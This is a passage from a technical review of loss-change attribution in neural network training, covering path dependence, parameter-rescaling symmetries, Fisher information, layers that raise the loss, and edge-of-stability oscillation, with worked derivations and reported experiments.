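For a quadratic loss, one can calculate exactly what the convention does. This is a derivation from the definition of a share, not a published finding. After a fraction $s$ of the step the gradient is $g + sH\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Its average over the step is $g + \tfrac{1}{2}H\Delta$, so parameter $i$'s share is

$$A_i = g_i\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_i (H\Delta)_i = g_i\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\Delta_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

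The terms $g_i\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\Delta_i^2$ are the loss change that parameter $i$ would cause by moving alone, and the sum at the end contains its interactions with other parameters. The interaction between $i$ and $j$ adds $H_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$ to the total loss change, and each parameter gets half of this along the straight line. If $i$ moved all the way before $j$ started, $j$ would get the whole interaction. The equal split is the average of the two orders. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the straight line agrees with the average over all orders for a class of functions that includes every quadratic.

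For other losses, the straight line still splits each interaction equally, but the interaction's size depends on the curvature along the whole line. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) replaces $\tfrac{1}{2}H$ with a weighted average of the Hessian. A formula of the same form can divide the loss change among training examples. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) approximates the loss by a quadratic over one step of SGD. Each example's Shapley value is then its gradient term plus half of its interactions with the batch.

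An interaction can determine whether a parameter appears to help or hurt. Suppose moving one parameter alone would lower the loss by 0.1, but its interaction with a second parameter raises the loss by 0.3. The first parameter's share is −0.1 if it moves first, +0.2 if it moves second, and +0.05 if both move together along the straight line.

The convention matters less when steps are shorter. Halving every parameter's movement halves the first-order terms, which are the same for every path, but cuts the interactions to a quarter, so the path within a very small step hardly matters. Ordinary training often takes larger steps. At the edge of stability, the curvature term in the sharpest direction is about as large as the first-order term. If that direction is spread evenly over 1,000 parameters, interactions between different parameters make up 99.9 percent of the curvature term.

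Adding up shares over a layer removes much of this ambiguity. When two parameters belong to the same layer, both parts of their interaction go into the same sum, so the convention affects only how interactions between layers are split.

Ruscio and colleagues measured an interaction of this kind in language models, although they divided the step by source instead of by layer. They trained models to classify the sentiment of sentences and then the topics of news articles, and measured the sentiment loss during the second stage. They separated each Adam step into the part due to the current gradient and the part due to earlier gradients stored in the momentum. In one step of Pythia-410M, the sentiment loss rose by 0.139 nats. The curvature terms were +0.082 for the stored gradients, +0.013 for the current gradient and −0.054 for their interaction. The straight line assigns half of the interaction,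 −0.027, to each part. Moving one part entirely before the other would transfer roughly another −0.027 to the part that moved second, which is about a fifth of the loss change. This step was unusual, because first-order terms dominated 17 of the 19 large loss increases that passed the numerical checks in the random sample that included it.

A researcher can test how much the convention matters for layers without computing any gradients. Starting from the old parameters, the program moves the layers to their new values one at a time and records how much each move changes the loss. That change is the layer's share for this order. The program then repeats the process in reverse order. For a quadratic loss, the average of a layer's two shares is exactly its straight-line share. A large gap between the two shares means that the layer's share depends heavily on the path. A small gap is weaker evidence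 that the path matters little, because interactions with different layers can cancel. A network with 20 layers needs about 40 loss evaluations per step.

### When one component makes another useful

The dependence on order is most severe when two parameters work only in combination. Take the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

where $ab$ is the network's output and 1 is the correct answer. One can think of $a$ as an earlier component that computes a feature and $b$ as a later component that uses it. The loss is ½ at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 1), so the total change is −½ on any path. The following shares are again a derivation:

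| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|
| a moves first, then b | 0 | −½ |
| b moves first, then a | −½ | 0 |
| Both move together | −¼ | −¼ |

While $a$ moves alone, $b$ is still zero, so the output stays at zero and the loss stays at ½. When $b$ then moves, $a$ is already 1 and the loss falls from ½ to 0, so $b$ gets the whole decrease. If they move together, with $a = b = s$, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter is $-s(1-s^2)$, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives each a share of −¼. Simpson's rule gives this value exactly. The first-order estimate is zero for both parameters because the gradient is zero at the starting point. For the same reason, plain gradient descent starting exactly at (0, 0) would never move, so the example shows how the loss change from a given movement is divided, not a realistic training run.

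The order in which $a$ and $b$ move is a convention within a single step, but the training run determines it across steps. If training moves $a$ in one step and $b$ in the next, the shares are 0 and −½ for any path chosen within each step. These shares correctly show that the loss fell while $b$ was moving, but not that $b$ could lower the loss only because $a$ had already moved. A component that makes later learning possible can therefore have a share of zero, which matters when studying circuits in which one attention head depends on another and when trying to locate a transition.

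A researcher who has only the checkpoints before and after these two steps would instead find −¼ for each parameter.

### Rescaling parameters

Changing a weight's units does not affect its share. If a program stores a weight in thousandths, so that 0.5 becomes 500, the weight's movements become 1,000 times larger and its slope 1,000 times smaller, so their product stays the same. More generally, any fixed, invertible linear change of coordinates within a block of parameters preserves the block's total share, though it can redistribute the share inside the block.

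This holds for two descriptions of the same run, but an optimizer working in the new units would usually take different steps. A nonlinear change of coordinates, such as storing the logarithm of each weight, can also change the shares, because a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones.

Rescaling during training can give parameters nonzero shares even when the network has learned nothing. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix changes neither the head's output nor the loss. If no other parameters move, the shares of the two matrices must therefore sum to zero, but each share is usually nonzero. One matrix then appears to help and the other appears to hurt by the same amount.

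The two-factor loss illustrates the size of this effect. At $a = 1$ and $b = ½$, the product is ½ and the loss is 0.125. A step to $a = 2$ and $b = ¼$ leaves both unchanged. Along the straight line between these points, the share of $a$ is −0.172 and the share of $b$ is +0.172, each larger in magnitude than the remaining loss. Every further doubling of $a$ and halving of $b$ adds the same amounts, so the shares can grow without limit while the network's function stays the same. These results are also derived, not measured on a real network.

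Summing the shares over the query and key matrices removes the problem, since the two shares cancel. The value and output matrices have the same symmetry, so their shares should also be added together. The symmetry includes not only changes of scale but any invertible matrix applied to the queries, if its inverse compensates in the keys. In the small transformer that Power and colleagues used to study grokking, each head works with vectors of 32 numbers, so such a matrix has $32^2 = 1{,}024$ entries. The two pairs together therefore have 2,048 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the head's output, one eighth of the head's 16,384 parameters. In each pair, 496 of these directions are rotations, by the formula in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026).

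For grouped-query attention, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that transforming the key matrix shared by a group of heads requires a matching change to every query matrix in the group. The shares cancel only in the sum over the whole group, so no single head's share is free of this effect.

Whether such rescaling happens depends on the optimizer. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps the difference $QQ^\top - KK^\top$ constant, where $Q$ and $K$ are a head's query and key matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other would change this difference, so this idealized training never produces a pure rescaling. SGD preserves the difference approximately, and at a constant learning rate their bound on the error grows with the number of steps and the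 square of the learning rate. For a simplified Adam without running averages, their numerical tests found no such constant in attention layers, except when every matrix is a single number. The matrices may therefore drift under Adam, but these tests do not measure how far they drift in practice or how much this affects their shares.

### Comparison with Fisher information

Lan and colleagues argue that their method has two advantages over Fisher information, another way to assign a number to each parameter. Fisher information measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to a parameter:

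$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is an output drawn from the network's own predictions, and the average is over both. Lan and colleagues call shares "grounded" because the shares add up to the change in loss and have the same unit as the loss. They also point out that shares can be negative, whereas Fisher information can't because it is a squared quantity.

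Fisher information depends on the scale of the weights. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the loss unchanged. But it divides the first layer's Fisher information by 4 and multiplies the second's by 4. If each layer started with a total of 1, the sum would rise from 2 to 4.25.

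The argument is right about the total and the unit. It is also right about layers if the rescaling is a fixed change of units throughout the run. It fails if the rescaling happens during training, because the two layers then have equal and opposite shares, as a query matrix and a key matrix do. The fact that the shares sum to the loss change does not prove that each share has a unique value. The sign of a share may not be unique either, because it can depend on the path when interactions are large.

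The scale problem comes from using the entries $F_i$ without accounting for how far the parameters moved, and is not inherent in Fisher information. If $F$ is the full Fisher matrix, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions before and after a small step $\Delta$, which is measured in nats and does not depend on the units of the parameters. This quantity shows how much the predictions changed, while the sum of the shares shows whether the measured loss went up or down. Without the movement, Fisher information describes how sensitive the network is at one point in training, which is useful for deciding which parameters to protect from change. In Benzing's experiments on forgetting, for example, an estimate of sensitivity worked better than an unbiased estimate of the shares.

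### Shares and counterfactuals

A component's share also doesn't measure how training would have gone if that component had been frozen. Sun and Sundararajan describe a path as a long series of tiny changes, each of which moves one variable while the others stay fixed. A parameter's share adds up the effects of its own tiny changes, given the values the other parameters had at the time. If the parameter had been frozen, the other parameters would have had different gradients and moved differently.

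Two simple losses illustrate this. Reaching zero loss requires both parameters in $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. In $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2$, either parameter can bring the loss to zero alone. In both cases, the parameters start at zero and move together in a straight line until the loss is zero.

| | L = ½(1 − ab)², ending at (1, 1) | L = ½(1 − a − b)², ending at (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each parameter | −¼ | −¼ |
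| Final loss if a stays at 0 and b moves as before | ½ | ⅛ |
| Lowest possible loss if a stays at 0 and b can take any value | ½ | 0 |

The shares are identical, but freezing $a$ prevents all learning in one case and does no harm in the other if $b$ can adapt. A counterfactual differs from the share even when the other parameters move exactly as before. For a quadratic loss, undoing one parameter's movement removes all of its interactions with the others, while its share contains only half of them. The sum of these counterfactual effects over all parameters therefore counts every interaction twice and generally differs from the real loss change.

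So freezing a layer with a positive total share does not necessarily improve training. When Lan and colleagues froze one such layer in ResNet-20, the network did no better, because the other layers reduced the loss less.

Ruscio and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement for momentum. They recomputed the first-order contributions over 13 runs and found that the stored gradients, summed over each run, always pushed the model to give less probability to its old task's answers. They then reset the momentum at particular steps while keeping the update's length the same, and the immediate effect varied. At the eighth update of one run of SmolLM2-135M, a smaller language model, the normal step raised the old task's loss by 0.080 nats and the reset step lowered it by 0.036. At the same update in a run with a different random seed, the normal step lowered the loss by 0.038 and the reset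 step by only 0.012.

The resets seemed to help more consistently over a longer period. When Ruscio and colleagues continued training for 32 steps after each reset, the old task's loss ended lower on average in all six Adam runs. But a reset can also change how quickly the model learns the new task. When they compared Pythia models with the same loss on the new task, the average benefit to the old task was 0.026 nats at a new-task loss of 1.0, and at 0.75 the models with a reset were 0.004 nats worse.

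Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure how much a training example contributes. Retraining on different subsets measures its average contribution to the models that a learning algorithm produces, while dividing the loss change of a single run measures its contribution to the model from that run.

Another possible test is to remove parameters from the finished network. Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters of a small image classifier by scores from their own path-based method and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, except in the output layer. With 70 to 99 percent of the parameters removed, accuracy was comparable to that of an established pruning method that retrains the network along the way. Their scores identified parameters that the finished network could do without. But a parameter that mattered only early in training could also be removed without much loss of accuracy,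 because pruning at the end leaves the training run unchanged.

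## Parameters and layers that raise the loss

In the small vision networks that Lan and colleagues trained, nearly half of the parameters raised the loss at any given step, and in some networks entire layers raised it over the whole run. Oscillation explains much of the parameter result. The layer result is harder to explain, and attempts to stop layers from raising the loss had mixed results.

### Helping and hurting parameters

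Lan and colleagues trained the four image classifiers described earlier (the fully connected network and LeNet on digits, ResNet-20 and AllCNN on photographs) with Adam and with SGD at a momentum of 0.9. They also trained the fully connected network with SGD without momentum. At every step they counted how many parameters had negative shares and how many had positive ones. The table gives the percentage that helped, meaning those with negative shares, averaged over all steps and three runs.

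| Network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no momentum | 53.7% | – |
| Fully connected | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| AllCNN | 51.1% | 50.2% |

These figures leave out parameters with a share of exactly zero. About a fifth of the parameters in the fully connected network had a zero share, mostly because they connect to pixels that are blank in every image.

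The percentage was slightly higher at the start of training, but in ResNet-20 it was barely above 50 even during the first 2,000 steps, when the loss fell most. It was also similar in every layer. With different learning rates, momentum values or batch sizes, the percentage for ResNet-20 stayed between 50.3 and 51.6 as long as the network still trained well. A batch of 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, raised it to 56.2 but made test performance significantly worse.

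No fixed group of parameters was responsible for the decrease in loss. Zhou and colleagues report that in ResNet-20, the parameters that lowered the loss most often did so in 53 percent of steps, compared with 48 percent for those that lowered it least often.

In one ResNet-20 run, the average share was −2.4 billionths of a nat, which adds up to a decrease of about 3.3 nats over all parameters and steps. Individual shares spread so widely around this average that it is indistinguishable from zero on a histogram. Very large shares are also much more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. Lan and colleagues estimate that these heavy tails contribute about three times as much as Gaussian tails would. The percentage of helping parameters is therefore a poor guide to how fast a network learns, because it counts tiny and huge shares equally.

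Since about half of the parameters hurt at nearly every step, the network must be moving in many directions at once, some downhill and others uphill. If it only swung back and forth along one steep direction, each parameter's movement and slope would both be proportional to its component in that direction, and its share of the loss change would be proportional to the square of that component. The parameters would then all help in some steps and all hurt in others.

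### One cycle of an oscillation

Lan and colleagues plotted two parameters from ResNet-20's last layer between steps 50 and 200. One raised the loss most in that period, by a total of 0.0034 nats, and the other lowered it most, by 0.0030 nats. Each weight rose and fell together with its gradient, as happens when a parameter repeatedly crosses a minimum. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that these crossings, rather than mini-batch noise, cause the oscillation.

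Momentum produces such a cycle, for example, when one parameter $x$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ starts from rest at $x = 1$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9.

| Steps | Position at start and end | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1.000 to −0.029 | −0.500 | helps |
| 6–9 | −0.029 to −0.604 | +0.182 | hurts |
| 10–15 | −0.604 to 0.052 | −0.181 | helps |
| 16–19 | 0.052 to 0.362 | +0.064 | hurts |

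The parameter reaches the valley floor in step 5, but the running sum of past gradients is still 2.56, so it continues up the other side. The slope there has the opposite sign and reduces the running sum a little at every step. The sum changes sign in step 10, and the parameter starts back down. The parameter raises the loss in 8 of the 19 steps, even though there is no noise and the loss is very simple. Without momentum, the same learning rate would multiply $x$ by 0.9 at every step, and the loss would always fall.

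The decrease in training loss over steps 10 to 15 only offsets the increase over steps 6 to 9. In this example the swings die out, so the first descent still accounts for most of the total. In a real network, mini-batch noise and the movement of other parameters keep starting new swings, and the increases as a parameter moves uphill cancel most of the decreases as it moves downhill.

The gradient in the example changes sign about every ten steps, close to the average of 9.5 steps in ResNet-20 with SGD. But momentum cannot be the only cause. In the fully connected network without momentum, 46 percent of the parameters with nonzero shares still raised the loss on an average step, and weights reversed direction every 3.5 steps instead of every 13.6. Noisy gradients can move a parameter uphill directly, and a large enough step can carry it past the minimum and up the other side.

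### Layers with positive totals

In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the first and last layers had positive totals, even though summing over a whole layer and a whole run should remove most of this back-and-forth and leave every layer's total negative. Lan and colleagues repeated the run ten times and found the same pattern, with p-values below 0.0001 for both layers. All the other layers had negative totals at the same level of significance. The first layer has 432 weights and the last has 650 parameters, together well under 1 percent of the network.

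The first layer lowered the loss for a few hundred steps and then raised it by increasing amounts. Much of the last layer's contribution to raising the loss typically came in the first few steps.

Other networks and optimizers gave different patterns:

| Network | Optimizer | Layers with a positive total share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SGD | None |
| LeNet | SGD | None |
| ResNet-20 | SGD | First and last |
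| ResNet-20 | Adam | First; last two in some runs |
| AllCNN | SGD | Last |
| AllCNN | Adam | None |
| ResNet on MNIST | Not specified | Last |
| Two VGG-style networks | Not specified | Several |

Lan and colleagues trained a ResNet on MNIST to check whether the data or the network caused the effect. Its last layer hurt, although LeNet and the fully connected network had no hurting layers on the same digits, so the effect does not require photographs. They added VGG-style networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, after a reviewer asked how general the finding was. Architecture alone does not determine whether the last layer hurts either, because AllCNN's did with SGD but not with Adam. Lan and colleagues state that hurting layers are not universal.

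### What happened when they froze a layer

As noted earlier, freezing ResNet-20's first layer, which raises the loss as it trains, brought no benefit. When Lan and colleagues held the layer at its random starting values, the other layers helped less, especially the next two. They then let the first layer train until its running total was at its lowest and froze it there to keep its early contribution. Its total was now negative, but the other layers again helped less, which canceled the gain. Training the first layer with a learning rate ten times smaller hardly changed any layer's share.

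Freezing the last layer of ResNet-20 worked much better, lowering both the training loss and the test loss, with p-values below 0.001 over ten runs. The neighboring layers again reduced the loss less than they did without freezing, but freezing the last layer prevented a larger increase. Training the last layer with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 had a similar effect.

In AllCNN trained with SGD, the last layer also had a positive total, but freezing it raised the final loss. So freezing a layer with a positive total made no difference in one case, helped in another and did harm in this one. This fits the earlier point that a layer's share does not measure the effect of freezing it.

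In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer of the 2019 paper had already raised this problem, writing that the first layer's positive share leaves a researcher unsure whether to intervene. The authors agreed in their reply and warned against over-interpreting a positive total as a sign that a layer should be frozen or removed. They wrote that interactions between layers seemed to matter a lot, but that they did not yet fully understand them.

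Another reviewer objected to the labels "help" and "hurt", calling them "too simplistic and myopic". A parameter might raise the loss now in a way that lets it lower the loss by more later. The reviewer proposed testing the labels by taking a training step, finding the parameters that helped, undoing the step, and repeating it with only those parameters moving. If the labels correctly describe the parameters' effects on training, it should go at least as well as when all the parameters move.

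This would have been a demanding test. In ResNet-20 the positive and negative shares nearly cancel, so if the shares were independent effects, moving only the parameters with negative shares would lower the loss much faster than ordinary training does. Interactions between parameters could prevent that. For a quadratic loss, moving only these parameters changes the loss by the sum of their shares minus half of their interactions with the parameters held fixed. If those interactions are large and negative, much of the expected decrease in loss disappears.

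The authors replied that each share measures the effect of a single step, that hurting was often followed by helping, and that adding up shares over time gives a less short-sighted view. They did not run the experiment. The reviewer raised the paper's score from 4 to 5 but still thought the authors had not shown that the measure identifies what it is meant to identify. The other two reviewers also asked for more evidence of this kind, and one of them suggested skipping updates to test whether the effects were causal.

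Two of the reviewers pointed out that freezing the last layer was not new. The 2019 paper's contribution was to identify the layer by measurement and propose a reason for its behavior.

### The phase-lag hypothesis

Lan and colleagues argue that mini-batch noise alone cannot explain a hurting layer, because the mini-batch gradient equals the full training set's gradient on average. Zhou and colleagues add that oscillation alone should not explain it either, since a parameter that climbs one wall of a loss valley also comes back down.

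They hypothesize that all the layers oscillate and the last one lags slightly behind the others. The shape of the loss valley a layer moves in depends on the other layers' parameters. If the last layer climbs a wall of its valley, and the other layers flatten that wall before the last layer comes back down, the loss falls less on the way down than it rose on the way up.

The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$ illustrates this, with $x$ standing for the last layer and $c$ for the steepness that the other layers determine:

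| Movement | Share of x | Share of c |
|---|---|---|
| x climbs from 0 to 1 while c = 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| c falls from 1 to 0.2 while x = 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| x returns from 1 to 0 while c = 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The loss ends at zero, where it began, but $x$ appears to have hurt and $c$ to have helped.

To test the hypothesis, Lan and colleagues used more recent gradients to update the last layer of ResNet-20. With a momentum of $n/(n+1)$, the gradients in each update are $n$ steps old on average. They trained the last layer with delays from nine steps down to zero (momentum from 0.9 down to 0) and kept the other layers' momentum at 0.9. As the delay fell, the last layer's total moved almost linearly from positive to strongly negative. The other layers' totals rose, and those of the layers next to the last one eventually became positive.

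The change in the neighboring layers is weaker evidence than it looks. All the layers' shares must add up to the total change in loss, so if the last layer's share falls by more than the final loss does, the other layers' combined share has to rise.

The larger problem is that the test changed the step size as well as the delay. Under a steady gradient $g$, a parameter with momentum moves by $\eta g/(1-\beta)$ per step, which equals $(n+1)\eta g$ when $\beta = n/(n+1)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the effective step size therefore fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 as the delay fell from nine to zero, so any response linear in the delay is also linear in the effective step size.

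The earlier run with a smaller learning rate helps to separate the effect of step size from that of the delay. It used a learning rate of 0.01 with a momentum of 0.9, which gives the same effective step size as a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum but keeps the delay of nine steps. The shares in that run resembled those with a frozen last layer, so the last layer contributed little in either direction. Without the delay, the last layer lowered the loss a great deal. Smaller steps can thus explain why the last layer stopped raising the loss, but probably not why it began to lower the loss so much.

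Even this comparison is imperfect, because momentum also changes how much curvature training can tolerate. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured the curvature along mini-batch gradients in small image classifiers. During training it rose and then settled near $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for small batches and near $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large ones. Put into these formulas, the three settings of the last layer give:

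| Learning rate | Momentum | Effective step size | Mean delay | Small-batch level | Large-batch level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9 steps | 2 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 steps | 20 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 steps | 20 | 380 |

Removing the momentum raises the curvature level tenfold in the small-batch case and nearly halves it in the large-batch case. The two settings with equal effective step sizes have the same curvature level only for small batches, and Andreyev and colleagues note that much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls between the two cases. Their formulas assume one setting throughout the network, so they are only a rough guide to a single layer. Andreyev and colleagues also found that SGD with and without momentum took different paths even when the effective step sizes matched and the curvature settled at about the same level.

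The momentum test supports the idea that old gradients make a layer's share worse. It does not establish that the last layer lags in an ordinary run, where every layer has the same momentum and any lag would need another cause. Comparing the timing of the swings in different layers would test this more directly.

### Noise and curvature together

The argument that ruled out mini-batch noise is also incomplete. It holds for the first-order part of a share but ignores curvature. Consider a parameter with slope $g$, curvature $h$ and mini-batch noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in its slope. Under plain SGD its average share in one step is

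$$-\eta g^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h\left(g^2 + \sigma^2\right)$$

The parameter raises the loss on average when $\eta h\,(1 + \sigma^2/g^2)$ is greater than 2. Without noise, this is the earlier condition that $\eta h$ exceeds 2. If the slope is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, $\eta h$ only has to exceed about 0.02. Noise that is zero on average can therefore raise the loss on average, as in the earlier example of a parameter pushed off the valley floor.

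Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for groups of directions in a quadratic loss in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*. When the steep directions are much steeper than the rest, over a range of step sizes the part of the update in the steep directions raises the expected loss and the remaining part lowers it.

However, noise cannot keep raising the loss indefinitely in a valley whose shape never changes. A parameter's shares over a run would then add up to its height at the end minus its height at the start, and the slope pulls it back more strongly the higher it climbs. A layer can keep raising the loss only if other layers keep flattening the wall it has climbed, as $c$ does in the example. This flattening is necessary whether noise or a lag pushes the layer up the wall.

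### Oscillation at the edge of stability

Later research on gradient descent gives a reason for the flattening. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe a cycle in full-batch training at the edge of stability, where the highest curvature $S$ stays near $2/\eta$:

1. Training raises $S$ above $2/\eta$.
2. The parameters start to swing along the steepest direction, and the swings grow until the loss rises.
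3. The swings cause $S$ to fall below $2/\eta$.
4. The swings shrink, and $S$ begins to rise again.

The third item follows from the gradient. At a distance $x$ from the valley floor, the loss contains a term $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$. The gradient of this term includes $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2\nabla S$, so gradient descent also moves the parameters toward places where $S$ is lower, and this effect grows as $x^2$. The same happens with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, whose slope with respect to $c$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$.

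Repeated cycles would give the steep direction a positive total loss change, even without noise, momentum or differences in delay between layers. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the limit $2/\eta$ is 200. Suppose the swings grow from almost nothing to a size of 0.1 while $S$ is 220. This raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 220 \times 0.01 = 1.1$. Then $S$ falls to 180, which lowers the loss by 0.2. This decrease is allocated to the other directions, because their movement reduced $S$. When the swings shrink again, the steep direction lowers the loss by only 0.9, so its net change over the cycle is +0.2, while that of the other directions is −0.2. The swings are tiny while $S$ climbs back to 220, so the climb barely changes the loss.

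Cohen and colleagues derived their averaged description of this regime informally and checked it against real training runs. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later justified it mathematically. Both deal with full-batch training, but something similar seems to happen with mini-batches, which the 2019 experiments used. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that random movements in the steep directions also lower the curvature, without meaningfully reducing the loss. In the experiments of *BSFA* (2025), smaller updates in the steep directions made convergence smoother, which resembles the benefit of a lower learning rate for ResNet-20's last layer.

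A steep direction can involve every layer of a network, so steep directions explain why a particular layer raises the loss only if they lie largely within that layer. There is some evidence that they do for the last layer. Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, found that the overall size of the output layer's weights is a good indicator of how the highest curvature changes during full-batch training. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why the first layer raises the loss.

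The speed of the oscillations also fits the theory only partly. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* describes how the gradient along the steepest directions changes sign at every step at the edge of stability, but in ResNet-20 the gradient of an average parameter took 9.5 steps to change sign. The worked example with momentum oscillated at nearly the same rate at $\eta h = 0.1$, which is far below the full-batch limit of 3.8 for a momentum of 0.9 and half the small-batch level of 0.2. Most of the swings that Lan and colleagues recorded in individual parameters were therefore probably slower swings in directions of moderate curvature. The fast swings could still account for a layer's total if their effects accumulate while those of the slower swings cancel. Checking this would require measuring how much of the first and last layers' positive shares comes from the steepest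 directions.

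## When different layers learn

Studies have found that, from one step to the next, a network's layers tend to make their largest contributions to reducing the loss at exactly the same moments. Over thousands of steps, however, different layers account for most of the decrease at different times. These findings are compatible because they concern different timescales. The long-run pattern also depends on how large the layers are and how far the optimizer moves them.

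### Peaks on the same step

Lan and colleagues looked for steps on which a layer lowered the loss more than it did on the steps just before and after. They kept the 20 largest of these peaks for each layer of the fully connected MNIST network, and 12 of the 20 fell on the same step in all three layers. They repeated the analysis for each digit, measuring the loss only on images of that digit. All three layers peaked together on an average of 9.4 steps per digit.

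Some peaks will coincide by chance, especially early in training, when most learning happens and the peaks crowd together. To measure the effect of chance, Lan and colleagues shifted each layer's peaks by a random amount, from two steps earlier to two steps later. The average number of aligned peaks fell from 9.4 to 0.4 (p < 0.001). Such small shifts keep the crowding almost intact, so the difference must come from exact timing. Three random shifts are all equal with probability 1/25, so about 0.38 of the 9.4 real alignments should remain after shifting. That accounts for nearly all of the 0.4, so accidental alignments must be rare in this network.

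The evidence from ResNet-20 is more mixed. Lan and colleagues examined its first 400 steps, by which point it classified 65 percent of test images correctly. Of its 22 weight layers, between 6 and 10 peaked together on an average of 16.6 steps per class, and at least 11 did so on 5.8 steps. They give no shifted count for this network, but we can estimate how often layers would peak together by chance. If each layer's 20 peaks were scattered independently over all 400 steps, 6 to 10 layers would coincide on about 0.2 steps. If the peaks were crowded into 100 of those steps, 6 to 10 layers would coincide on about 27. Crowding alone could therefore explain the 16.6 steps but not easily the 5.8, because even in the crowded case at least 11 layers would coincide on fewer than 0.2 steps.

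To find the cause of the synchronization, Lan and colleagues also plotted the peaks of the gradients and the movements separately. The gradient peaks formed a clearly different pattern from the share peaks. Movement in a given step is the same for every digit's loss, so it cannot by itself explain why the peaks differ between digits. The researchers concluded that the synchronization comes from both gradients and movements.

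This comparison leaves out the angle between the gradient and the movement. A mini-batch that represents the training set unusually well can bring every layer's movement closer to the downhill direction, which makes all the shares larger even if no gradient or movement gets longer. All layers learn from the same mini-batch, and backpropagation computes all their gradients from the same errors at the output, so their learning should be somewhat synchronized. Lan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

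A similar effect appeared within layers. In ResNet-20, the shares of the loss change allocated to weights that belong to the same input or output of a layer rose and fell together significantly more than those of unrelated weights.

### Two timescales

A made-up example shows how layers can peak together and still learn at different times. The shares are in millionths of a nat.

| Step | Share of layer A | Share of layer B |
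|---|---|---|
| 101 | −8 | −1 |
| 102 | −16 | −2 |
| 103 | −8 | −1 |
| 5,001 | −1 | −4 |
| 5,002 | −2 | −8 |
| 5,003 | −1 | −4 |

Both layers peak at steps 102 and 5,002, but layer A produces 89 percent of the decrease in loss in the first period and 20 percent in the second. The peak test compares each layer with itself one step earlier and later, so it doesn't detect slow changes in the balance between layers. Adding up shares over a long period removes the step-to-step variation but preserves that balance.

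A peak in the loss change allocated to one layer is therefore weak evidence that this layer in particular is learning, because the other layers probably peaked too. A lasting change in the layer's proportion of the total is more informative. The transformer studies below all concern the longer timescale, and none repeats the single-step test.

### Translation models

Zhu and colleagues trained two translation models, one from German to English and the other from English to German. In each model, the encoder layers process the source sentence and the decoder layers generate the translation. The first and last encoder layers had the largest shares of the encoder's loss decrease, and the layers between them had smaller shares. In the decoder, the shares grew toward the last layer. The encoder and decoder layers contributed similar amounts overall, while the word embeddings and the output matrix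 contributed little.

The largest contributor in the encoder is the last layer according to the paper's introduction, but the first layer according to its conclusion. This inconsistency matters little because both versions fit the pattern of large shares at the two ends.

More importantly, Zhu and colleagues divided each group's share by its number of parameters. This does not affect comparisons between encoder layers, which are all the same size, but it makes large groups look less important. For example, with vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an embedding table has 16.4 million parameters, while a standard encoder layer has about 3.1 million. If both lowered the loss by the same amount, the embedding table would appear to contribute only about a fifth as much as the layer.

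Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the embeddings have small shares because they receive fewer updates. The embedding of an input word gets a gradient only when the word occurs in the batch, whereas every token passes through the layers. In support, they sorted the vocabulary into 25 groups by frequency and found that the most frequent words accounted for most of the embeddings' share.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked each layer's share of the loss decrease over training. Higher layers generally contributed more than lower ones in every period, which they took as support for an earlier finding that lower layers converge first. But a layer that contributes more in every period need not finish later. Showing that lower layers finish first would require their share of the decrease to fall as training went on.

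### Three training objectives

Vázquez and colleagues followed the shares over time in more detail and compared three training objectives:

- In masked language modeling, the model predicts missing tokens from the text on both sides. The training program selects 15 percent of the tokens for prediction and replaces most of them with a mask symbol.
- In causal language modeling, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it.
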